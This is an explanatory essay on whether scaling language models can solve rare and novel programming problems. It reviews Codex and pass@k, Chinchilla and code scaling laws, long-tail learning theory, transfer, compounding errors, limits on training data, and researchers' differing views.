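# Can scaling language models solve novel and rare programming problems, or do current methods hit a ceiling?

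## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Programs are text, so it can write them too, and companies have sold language models as programming tools since 2021. Few people deny that the models handle common work well, such as writing a web form, a sorting routine or a call to a popular library. The disagreement is about problems unlike those in the training data. Some researchers expect larger models, more data and more training to make the models equally good at these problems, while others expect current methods to hit a ceiling. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the words "scaling", "hard" and "ceiling" to mean different things.

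### How a language model comes to write code

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, engineers gather a very large collection of text and code and have the network predict each next piece of it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuation more probable. The network learns syntax, library calls and standard algorithms because they help it predict. A pattern that occurs in a million files shapes the parameters far more than one that occurs in three. This imbalance matters because of the *long tail*, the many kinds of problem that are each rare in the training data but together make up a large share of the problems people need solved.

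The next stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. The model makes several attempts at a problem that comes with an automatic check, usually a suite of tests, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to a passing attempt more likely. The method needs no human solution to copy, so in principle a model can arrive at programs that nobody has written down. However, it only works on problems that can be checked automatically and that the model occasionally solves, because the algorithm has nothing to reward when every attempt fails.

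Finally, developers build an *agent* by placing the model in a program that lets it edit files, run code, read the results and try again. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent system for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised to test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns. For the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately write and test programs that should turn each puzzle's input into its output, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules, in which the agents make a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Nobody trains the model on the test games, so whatever it learns about them is stored in those files and in its current input text.

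### The Codex paper of 2021

The modern history of the question starts with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021). They further trained GPT-3 family models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories, and called the result Codex. OpenAI reused the name in May 2025 for a software engineering agent, according to a note now on its *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021). The 2021 Codex was not trained with reinforcement learning and could not run its own code.

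Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a short description, and has an average of 7.7 tests to check whether the model's code works. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many public ones. More than ten repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data. A *semantic duplicate* is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but still teaches what is needed to solve it, so it is harder to spot than an exact copy.

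The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, where GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts it solved 70.2%, or 72.3% in the paper's table of results. The measure here is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

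1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the 200 all fail. If one program in 200 passes, which is about the rate they report for a function that undoes a cyclic shuffle of letters, the problem scores 0.5% on pass@1 and 50% on pass@100. With a large k, a model can therefore score well through solutions it finds only rarely, but using those solutions requires someone who can pick out the right program. A variant of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions scored 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the program, and 44.5% when the program with the highest average probability under the model was picked instead.

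Chen and colleagues acknowledged that Codex was "not sample efficient to train." Its training data included hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than any programmer sees in a career, yet they expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex. They also tested it on artificial tasks that chained simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added step cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a person who can chain two such steps can chain ten.

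### Four things that can grow

"Scaling" can mean using more parameters. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt with 300 million parameters and 28.8% with 12 billion. Scaling can also mean training on more data, or on more relevant data. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, performed about as well on HumanEval as a Codex model with 85 million. Only 8% of GPT-Neo's training text was GitHub code.

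Scaling can also mean more *inference compute*, the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more tool use. The jump from 28.8% to 70.2% came entirely from inference compute, with no change to the model's parameters. The remaining kind of scaling is more reinforcement learning, the only kind missing from the 2021 paper. A claim that "scaling" has stalled means little without specifying which kind has stopped improving results. In current systems, their effects are hard to separate. For example, Frieder reports 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available model on limited hardware, and credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

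### Three kinds of hard problem

A programming problem can be new even if the technique that solves it is well known. For example, a contest author might write an original puzzle about scheduling trams that can be solved with dynamic programming, a textbook method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. DeepMind built AlphaCode for this kind of problem, which can be very hard. On the competition-level part of APPS, a collection of coding problems, Chen and colleagues' model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt at each and 3.23% with a thousand.

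Other problems are hard because the language or the codebase is unfamiliar. COBOL, a business language from 1959, is the standard example. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 220 billion lines of COBOL in production, with fewer and fewer people able to maintain them. Much of that code runs inside financial institutions and isn't in public repositories. Even a simple task, such as changing how a bank rounds interest, can be hard because the model has never seen the system's conventions. The paper lists rare languages and specialized libraries as a separate challenge from high logical complexity.

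Other problems have never been solved. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was one until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it. The proof is code written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

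Strictly, a *novel problem* is one for which the training data contained neither the solution nor a close equivalent. An open conjecture meets this definition. The tram puzzle meets it only if nobody has published an equivalent puzzle, such as the same one about buses. The COBOL change may require no new idea and still fall in the long tail. Success on one kind of problem is weak evidence about the others, because a proof checker can give a model feedback on every attempt at a theorem, while a bank's undocumented rounding rule comes with no examples and perhaps no tests.

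### Four meanings of "ceiling"

Strictly, a *ceiling* is a level of performance that a type of model cannot exceed with more of the same inputs. For example, if a model type stayed at 60% on a fair test however many parameters, files and attempts its makers added, it would have hit a ceiling. People also use the word for weaker claims.

By a "ceiling", people often mean that gains are slowing. TechTalks' 2021 article *OpenAI Codex shows the limits of large language models* argued that Codex's performance followed a logarithmic curve, so each further increase in size improved performance less. The gains do shrink per added parameter, but not per tenfold increase in size. The published single-attempt scores rise by about 7 percentage points per tenfold increase among the smallest Codex models and about 10 among the largest.

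A third meaning is that scores keep rising, but the cost rises beyond what anyone wants to pay. Generating a hundred attempts costs about a hundred times as much as generating one. For this reason, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, publishes costs together with scores. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% for $26,000.

"Ceiling" can also mean the limit of a single training method. Imitating human text might stop producing improvements while reinforcement learning, or a method not yet invented, continues to produce them. Someone who holds this view can predict a ceiling for pretraining and still expect AI to keep improving.

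Scores can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to these. One is *saturation*, when the best models score so near the top of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and the organizers are building a successor. Researchers partly avoid the problem by measuring a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which they predict that a model will succeed half the time. This measure has no maximum score, but researchers need sufficiently long tasks to use it.

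Poor *elicitation* is another reason. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and budget a test uses to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is a clean example because the model stayed the same. One setting let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other compacted the record as it grew. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

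### Who holds what

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has described language models as doing approximate retrieval. In his view, a model assembles an answer from remembered material that resembles the question rather than deriving it from principles. A correct program is then weak evidence that the model derived it, because the training data may have contained something similar. If he is right, performance should fall as problems become less like that data, and reliable results should require an external program to check the model's proposals.

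Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, is the best-known proponent of the view that language models are a dead end. The phrase "dead end" comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. In Patel's summary, the models cannot learn on the job, so the field will need a new architecture however much it scales them. Sutton acted on this view in July 2026, when he left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build systems that learn in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

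Sutton makes the argument in two parts in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. First, the internet is finite and the world is vastly larger, so a method that learns from human text eventually runs short of data. Sutton calls synthetic data, which programs or models generate, "a big mistake", because a small program produces only a small world. Second, a model doesn't learn after release, because its weights "never change" however much it converses. The interviewers replied that self-driving companies train successfully in simulators, and that assistants already pick up information from the conversation and from stored memories. Javed, Sutton's co-founder, answered that human engineers must build and repair each simulator, and that text given to a model changes its state but not what it has learned. He granted that the coding tool Cursor updates the weights of some models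 from users' behavior, but only in large batches pooled across many people.

Sutton's position on programming is milder than the label suggests. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes a 2026 speech in which Sutton said discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. Pure imitation supplies variation but no way to identify which new ideas are good. Tests can provide that evaluation, and Sutton counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, among systems already "capable of true creativity and true discovery". At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Sutton said that learning from human data had reached its limit, the business reporter 金 (2026) wrote in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"). Two days later, in an interview 金 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton called agents a turning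 point back toward learning from experience. These statements describe a limit of one training method, and that limit should matter least for code.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, now bases his case on reliability and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested, which is a prediction about cost. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) reports a related headline finding from the Stanford AI100 study, that scaling is "hitting limits", though the phrase alone could have any of the four meanings.

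Chollet's most quoted line is that OpenAI set back progress toward human-level AI by five to ten years. He was complaining that language models had absorbed the field's attention at the expense of other ideas. The line predates the October 2026 column that revived it, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The ARC Prize organization, which Chollet co-founded, has changed its position since he said this. Faisal reports that after the 2026 results, its team said leading systems can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require a new idea and not only the application of known ones.

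People who expect the trend to continue cite past results. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that performance improved smoothly with model size, and Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI, describes the proofs of November 2026 as still coming "fast and furious". People on this side need not believe that pretraining alone will suffice. Patel, in the interview with Sutton, made the case that language models could serve as a foundation for systems that learn from experience. The two sides then disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can solve rare and novel problems when given tests, tools and its own notes, or whether it must keep learning after release.

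## What scaling laws predict for rare problems

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit such formulas to many small training runs and use them to plan large ones. The best-known laws describe average error over a body of text, and rare problems make up only a small fraction of that text. Predicting error on rare problems therefore requires extra assumptions about how often each skill occurs and how models learn it. Some reasonable assumptions imply that models will improve on rare problems so slowly that progress stalls in practice, while others imply much faster progress.

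### The formula for loss

Researchers call the error in these laws the *loss*. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, averaged over a test text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a loss of 0 would mean the model gave the right token a probability of 100% every time.

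Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. Because the terms are added together, more parameters can only partly make up for a shortage of data, and vice versa. The researchers concluded that developers should double the training tokens whenever they double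 the parameters. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same computing budget.

A later refit supported the conclusion but changed the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

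| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio hardly changes with the amount of computing power when α and β are nearly equal, so one ratio can serve for many budgets.

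### Why each tenfold increase buys less

With the corrected constants, using ten times as many parameters multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.3478, or about 0.45, and using ten times as much data multiplies the data term by about 0.43. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two terms are about 0.081 and 0.075, so the loss is 0.157 above the floor. Multiplying both parameters and data by ten reduces that excess to 0.069, a drop of 0.088. Doing so again reduces it to 0.030, a drop of 0.039. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each step takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less than half as much.

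The formula contains a ceiling in the strict sense, since no increase in N or D can take the loss below E. But this doesn't limit programming skill, because a model that reached E would predict every kind of program, including the rarest, as well as anything could. The exact value of E is also unknown. The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues raised the estimate by 0.12, which is most of the 0.157 gap between a Chinchilla-sized model's loss and the corrected E.

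For code the floor is even less certain. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on source code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and obtained

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

They also fitted a more flexible formula, the Farseer law, in which the data exponent changes with model size. It matched their runs slightly better, with a mean error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and it allows loss to approach zero. They suggest that scaling may therefore have no theoretical ceiling. The small difference in fit is weak evidence for such a strong claim, since zero loss would mean predicting every variable name and comment in unseen programs with certainty. It is safer to conclude that formulas can fit existing models almost equally well while predicting very different limits.

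Their data exponent is more relevant to rare problems. Ten times as much code only halves the data term, and in their largest test runs 150 tokens per parameter gave a lower loss than either 20 or 424. Luo and colleagues attribute this need for data to repetition, since most new code resembles old code and a model has to read a lot of it to find something unfamiliar. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a different paper with the same main title, trained 420 models on seven programming languages separately and found a different floor and different exponents for each. Python had the highest floor and gained the most from scale, so a curve fitted to Python can't be applied to Rust, let alone COBOL.

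### From the long tail to a power law

One explanation for why loss follows a power law is the long tail of rare items. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes the simplest learner that could show this effect. The learner sees items from an endless numbered list, stores the correct answer to each one, and fails on any item it has not seen before. If item k appears with probability p_k, the chance of an error after D examples is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^D over all items. Each term is the chance that item k comes next and was not among the first D examples. This error would fall exponentially with D if there were a fixed number of equally common items, but it can fall very slowly when there is an endless tail of ever rarer items.

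*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to neural networks. It assumes that a network learns separate skills, called quanta, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Rank the skills from most to least common, and suppose that examples call for skill k with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). The number a is positive, and a smaller a means a heavier tail.
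2. Suppose that the network learns a skill after a fixed number of examples of it, τ. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k.
3. The rarest skill it learns, number n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Hence n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+a)).
4. The unlearned share is the total frequency of all skills beyond n, which is proportional to n^−a. Substituting for n gives D^(−a/(1+a)).

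Hutter's memorizing learner follows the same law. Michaud and colleagues add that if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the unlearned share falls as N^−a, where N is the model's parameter count.

How quickly the unlearned share falls as data grows depends on a. If a = 1, the exponent is 1/2, and a hundredfold increase in data cuts the unlearned share tenfold. If a = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, and a tenfold increase in data cuts it by only about 19%. Halving it then takes about 2,000 times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes 100 billion times as much. A model that has learned the million most common skills lacks the right skill for less than one in a million examples if a = 1, but for about 24% of examples if a = 0.1.

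This is the strongest theoretical case for a practical ceiling. Models could learn any skill in principle, but learning ever rarer skills soon takes more resources than any budget allows. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) restates the argument in terms of a "coverage frontier" that training extends to rarer skills.

### How heavy is the tail?

Michaud and colleagues tried to measure a. Across six models in Pythia, a family of open language models, average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. In their theory that exponent equals a, so ten times as much data would cut the unlearned share by only 16%. They also sorted 10,000 correct predictions from the smallest Pythia model into groups that seemed to use the same internal machinery, then ranked the groups by size. The sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty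 in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the tail could be very heavy or much lighter.

The Chinchilla data suggest a lighter tail. Setting a/(1 + a) equal to the corrected data exponent of 0.3658 gives a = 0.58, which means ten times as much data cuts the unlearned share by 57%. Much of the gap between 16% and 57% may come from different fitting methods. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law to the average loss itself, whereas the Chinchilla formula subtracts a floor first. If the loss flattens toward a floor, a power law fitted without one will have too small an exponent. Subtracting a floor can cause the opposite error, because skills so rare that none of the test models learned them add a nearly constant amount to the loss, and the fitted floor can include that amount along with the true unpredictability.

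The theory also fits the relation between exponents poorly. It implies that β should equal α/(1 + α), which is 0.26 for the corrected fit, but the measured value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern. The theory predicted the exponent for model size well but usually predicted slower gains from longer training than networks showed. Michaud and colleagues saw this even in an artificial task they had built to suit their theory, which had 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. A puzzle ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took about six and a half times as long.

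*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that power laws in data produce power laws in error for some simple mathematical models. But it isn't clear how well those models represent language models. Hutter called the memorizing learner "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, since it never generalizes from one item to another. It retrieves only exact matches, which makes it an extreme version of the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati attributes to language models.

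### A direct test with planted tasks

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into ordinary training text to test how rarity affects learning. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The other was to add them in modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them held back for testing so that a model couldn't pass by memorizing. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand times per training batch to once in ten batches.

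In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models learned frequent tasks before rare ones, as the long-tail theory requires, and only the larger models learned the rarer versions. Models learned a task less well when the same number of examples came in bunches with longer gaps between them, which is evidence against the idea that learning a task takes a fixed number of examples. In a companion experiment on simple regression tasks, this decline was much steeper in small networks.

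Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference. Each batch of ordinary text adjusts the same parameters that the rare task needs, and in a small model those adjustments erase what it learned from the last rare examples before the next ones arrive. A larger model has already learned the common tasks well, so ordinary text changes its parameters less and it retains what it learned about the rare task. If they are right, a small model can hit a ceiling on a rare task that more of the same data mixture won't lift, even though its parameters could represent the solution. A larger model can pass that ceiling, and perhaps a small one can too if it sees the task more often, which Huang and colleagues suggest may cost less than training a larger model. They did not test models near the size of current leading systems, and their tasks were only three tokens long, so the result is stronger evidence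 for the mechanism than for any forecast about software.

### Rare problems made from common skills

Many rare programming problems combine common skills, whereas the long-tail derivation counts each one as a separate skill. The puzzle about scheduling trams may be new, but solving it takes dynamic programming, a loop and some care with indices, all of which are common. A thousand skills can form about a billion ordered sequences of three. If a model can combine skills it already has, its training set doesn't need to contain every sequence, and relatively few skills are enough for a long tail of problems. Michaud and colleagues found a hint of such combination in real text. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, which they took as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills.

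In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), specialized skills, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop, build on simpler ones. Improvement still follows a slow power law, but the law comes from the shape of the network of dependencies, and the frequencies of the skills need not follow a power law themselves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds an S-shaped learning curve for data generated by nested rules. Error barely falls until the training set reaches a certain size and then drops quickly, so extrapolating from the early part of the curve would wrongly suggest that progress had stopped. The training set size at which error drops grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting, so deeply layered problems would require far more data.

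A model that has the skills a problem requires may still fail to combine them. The 2021 Codex failed far more often with each simple step added to a task. Whether a model can solve a rare problem then depends on how reliably it can chain what it knows.

### Transfer from text to code

A model can also bring knowledge from one kind of data to another. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much English text helps a model learn Python. They trained some models on Python alone and others on text first and then Python. For each pretrained model they asked how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from nothing, to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed

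D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python in the second stage. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the text was worth about a thousand times as much Python as the model actually saw. Making a model ten times larger was worth about as much as having a hundred times more Python.

With a small, fixed amount of Python, the models trained from scratch soon hit a ceiling as they grew, while the pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly. If the same holds for other languages, a shortage of COBOL code matters less for a large general model than the long-tail formula implies, because the model needs fewer examples of each COBOL skill.

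Python is a favorable test case, though, because so much English text has been written about it. Hernandez and colleagues also measured loss, not whether programs worked. When Python data was plentiful, their smallest models did substantially worse if they had trained on text first than if they had trained only on Python. Luo and colleagues later found a related reversal, in which mixing text into the training data helped code models at small budgets but hurt them at larger ones.

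Transfer between programming languages is uneven too. Yang and colleagues trained some models on two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language, and others on one pass over the same tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. Six of the seven languages improved whichever language was added. Java improved most, its loss falling from 0.903 to 0.718 with C#, but Python got slightly worse with most additions. Part of the improvement may have come from replacing repeated data with new data, and each language tested had far more data than a rare one would.

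*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that allows for a lasting shortfall:

L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data and f is the amount of data from the task. Unlimited pretraining removes the first term in the parentheses but leaves G, the transfer gap, which only more data from the task can shrink. If G is large for some old banking language, general text will never fully replace examples of it. Hernandez and colleagues varied model size but not the amount of pretraining text, so their result doesn't rule out such a gap.

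### Small errors over many steps

Even when a model has every skill it needs, a long program gives it many chances to slip. If it completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

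H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. The improvement looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, at less than one percentage point, but the model can now complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

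The arithmetic of compounding is right, but the length of a feasible job, H, can still grow slowly with data. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling H requires halving the error rate. If the error rate falls with data as the unlearned share does, ten times as much data makes the feasible job 3.2 times as long when a = 1, but only 23% longer when a = 0.1. Compounding gives small gains a larger practical value, but the tail still determines how much data they require.

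Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on long chains. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to be one of execution. Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step.

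Accuracy also fell as the chain went on, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. They named this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean record but still got worse after a faulty one, so size alone did not prevent the effect.

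Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer kept a steady accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add up the values of more than six words at a time. GPT-5 used reasoning to complete 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. Letting models answer several times and taking the majority vote helped only a little.

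These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. Programmers can start with a wrong plan, but they can also fix their mistakes. The formula leaves out such fixes. An agent that runs tests after each change can fix many mistakes, so it may complete far longer tasks than its accuracy per step suggests.

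### What an average can't settle

Compounding gains in per-step accuracy help least when the model usually fails a single step. If a job has 700 routine steps at 99.9% accuracy and one unfamiliar step at 5%, the whole job succeeds about 2.5% of the time, and perfecting the routine steps would only raise that to 5%. A hundred independent attempts would include at least one success about 92% of the time, but that helps only if a test suite or a person can identify a successful attempt.

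The average loss is almost no guide to whether a model has learned a particular rare skill. Suppose one token in a million depends on the skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 10 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.00001, while the standard error on the Chinchilla floor alone is 0.03. Two models can therefore have the same average loss even if only one of them can solve a given rare problem. In the artificial task of Michaud and colleagues, the average loss fell smoothly with scale, but the network learned each puzzle abruptly, at its own scale.

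Whether a model can solve a particular problem depends less on the exponent in a loss formula than on a few facts about the problem. If the problem breaks down into common skills and comes with tests, as the tram puzzle does, the long-tail law hardly applies, and success depends on how reliably the model chains steps and repairs errors. If it requires a bank's unpublished rounding rule, the rule's frequency in public text is zero, so no increase in D will bring it to the threshold τ, and someone has to give the model the rule. The heavy-tail forecast best fits the cases in between, where the needed knowledge is public but scarce and resembles little else. Even there, it assumes that developers don't change the mixture of training data. If someone knows in advance which rare skill people will need, collecting or generating ten times as many examples of it costs far less than collecting ten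 times as much of everything.

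## Records of data, computing power and diminishing returns

The long-tail argument depends on how much more data and computing power developers can add, and how much each addition improves a model. Some of this information is public. Researchers have estimated how much human text exists, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of pretraining losses for their models. OpenAI's loss fell slowly between 2022 and 2025, but coding ability grew faster after 2024 than before, as developers began to use computing power in other ways.

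### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when language models will have used up the text people have put on the public web. For a revised estimate of the stock of text in 2024, they multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

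Much of that text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could keep 10% to 40% of it without much loss of performance, and that training on it several times could have the effect of up to five times as much text. That leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens at the time, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in just under four years. The median forecast is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers also *overtrain*, which means they train a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio, because a smaller model takes less computing power to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock about a year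 sooner.

There is much less code than web text. At four bytes per token, the 159 gigabytes of Python used to train the 2021 Codex come to about 40 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the indexed web. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code among the kinds of data that are acutely scarce, and notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. For a rare language, the shortage started long before 2028, because developers can already collect most of the public code.

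Villalobos and colleagues did not expect the shortage to stop progress. Paying people to write more would hardly help, as ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but would violate their writers' privacy. Synthetic data looked more promising, though the evidence was mixed. Models that train repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic, but synthetic data had worked well where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, games and programming. Unlike essays, programs can be run against a test suite, so developers can discard those that fail before adding the rest to the training set.

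### What repeated data is worth

Developers can also reuse the data they have. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) ran controlled experiments on training for several passes, or *epochs*, over the same text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They extended the Chinchilla loss formula so that a repeated token counts for less than a new one. Repetition helped, with diminishing returns. Adding code to a text collection allowed a further twofold increase in scale. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the extended formula implies that endless repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, though reaching the upper figure would require very wasteful training.

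*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarizes later findings that repeated data loses nearly all its value after a few epochs, and that after many more, the loss on unseen text starts to rise again. So a developer can't make up for a small collection of COBOL by training the model on it a hundred times. However, the limit depends on the training method. Diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, tolerate repetition markedly better than standard models.

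### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not beat earlier models at coding. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years.

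Two years after these reports, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. The decline never stopped, though, and GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o.

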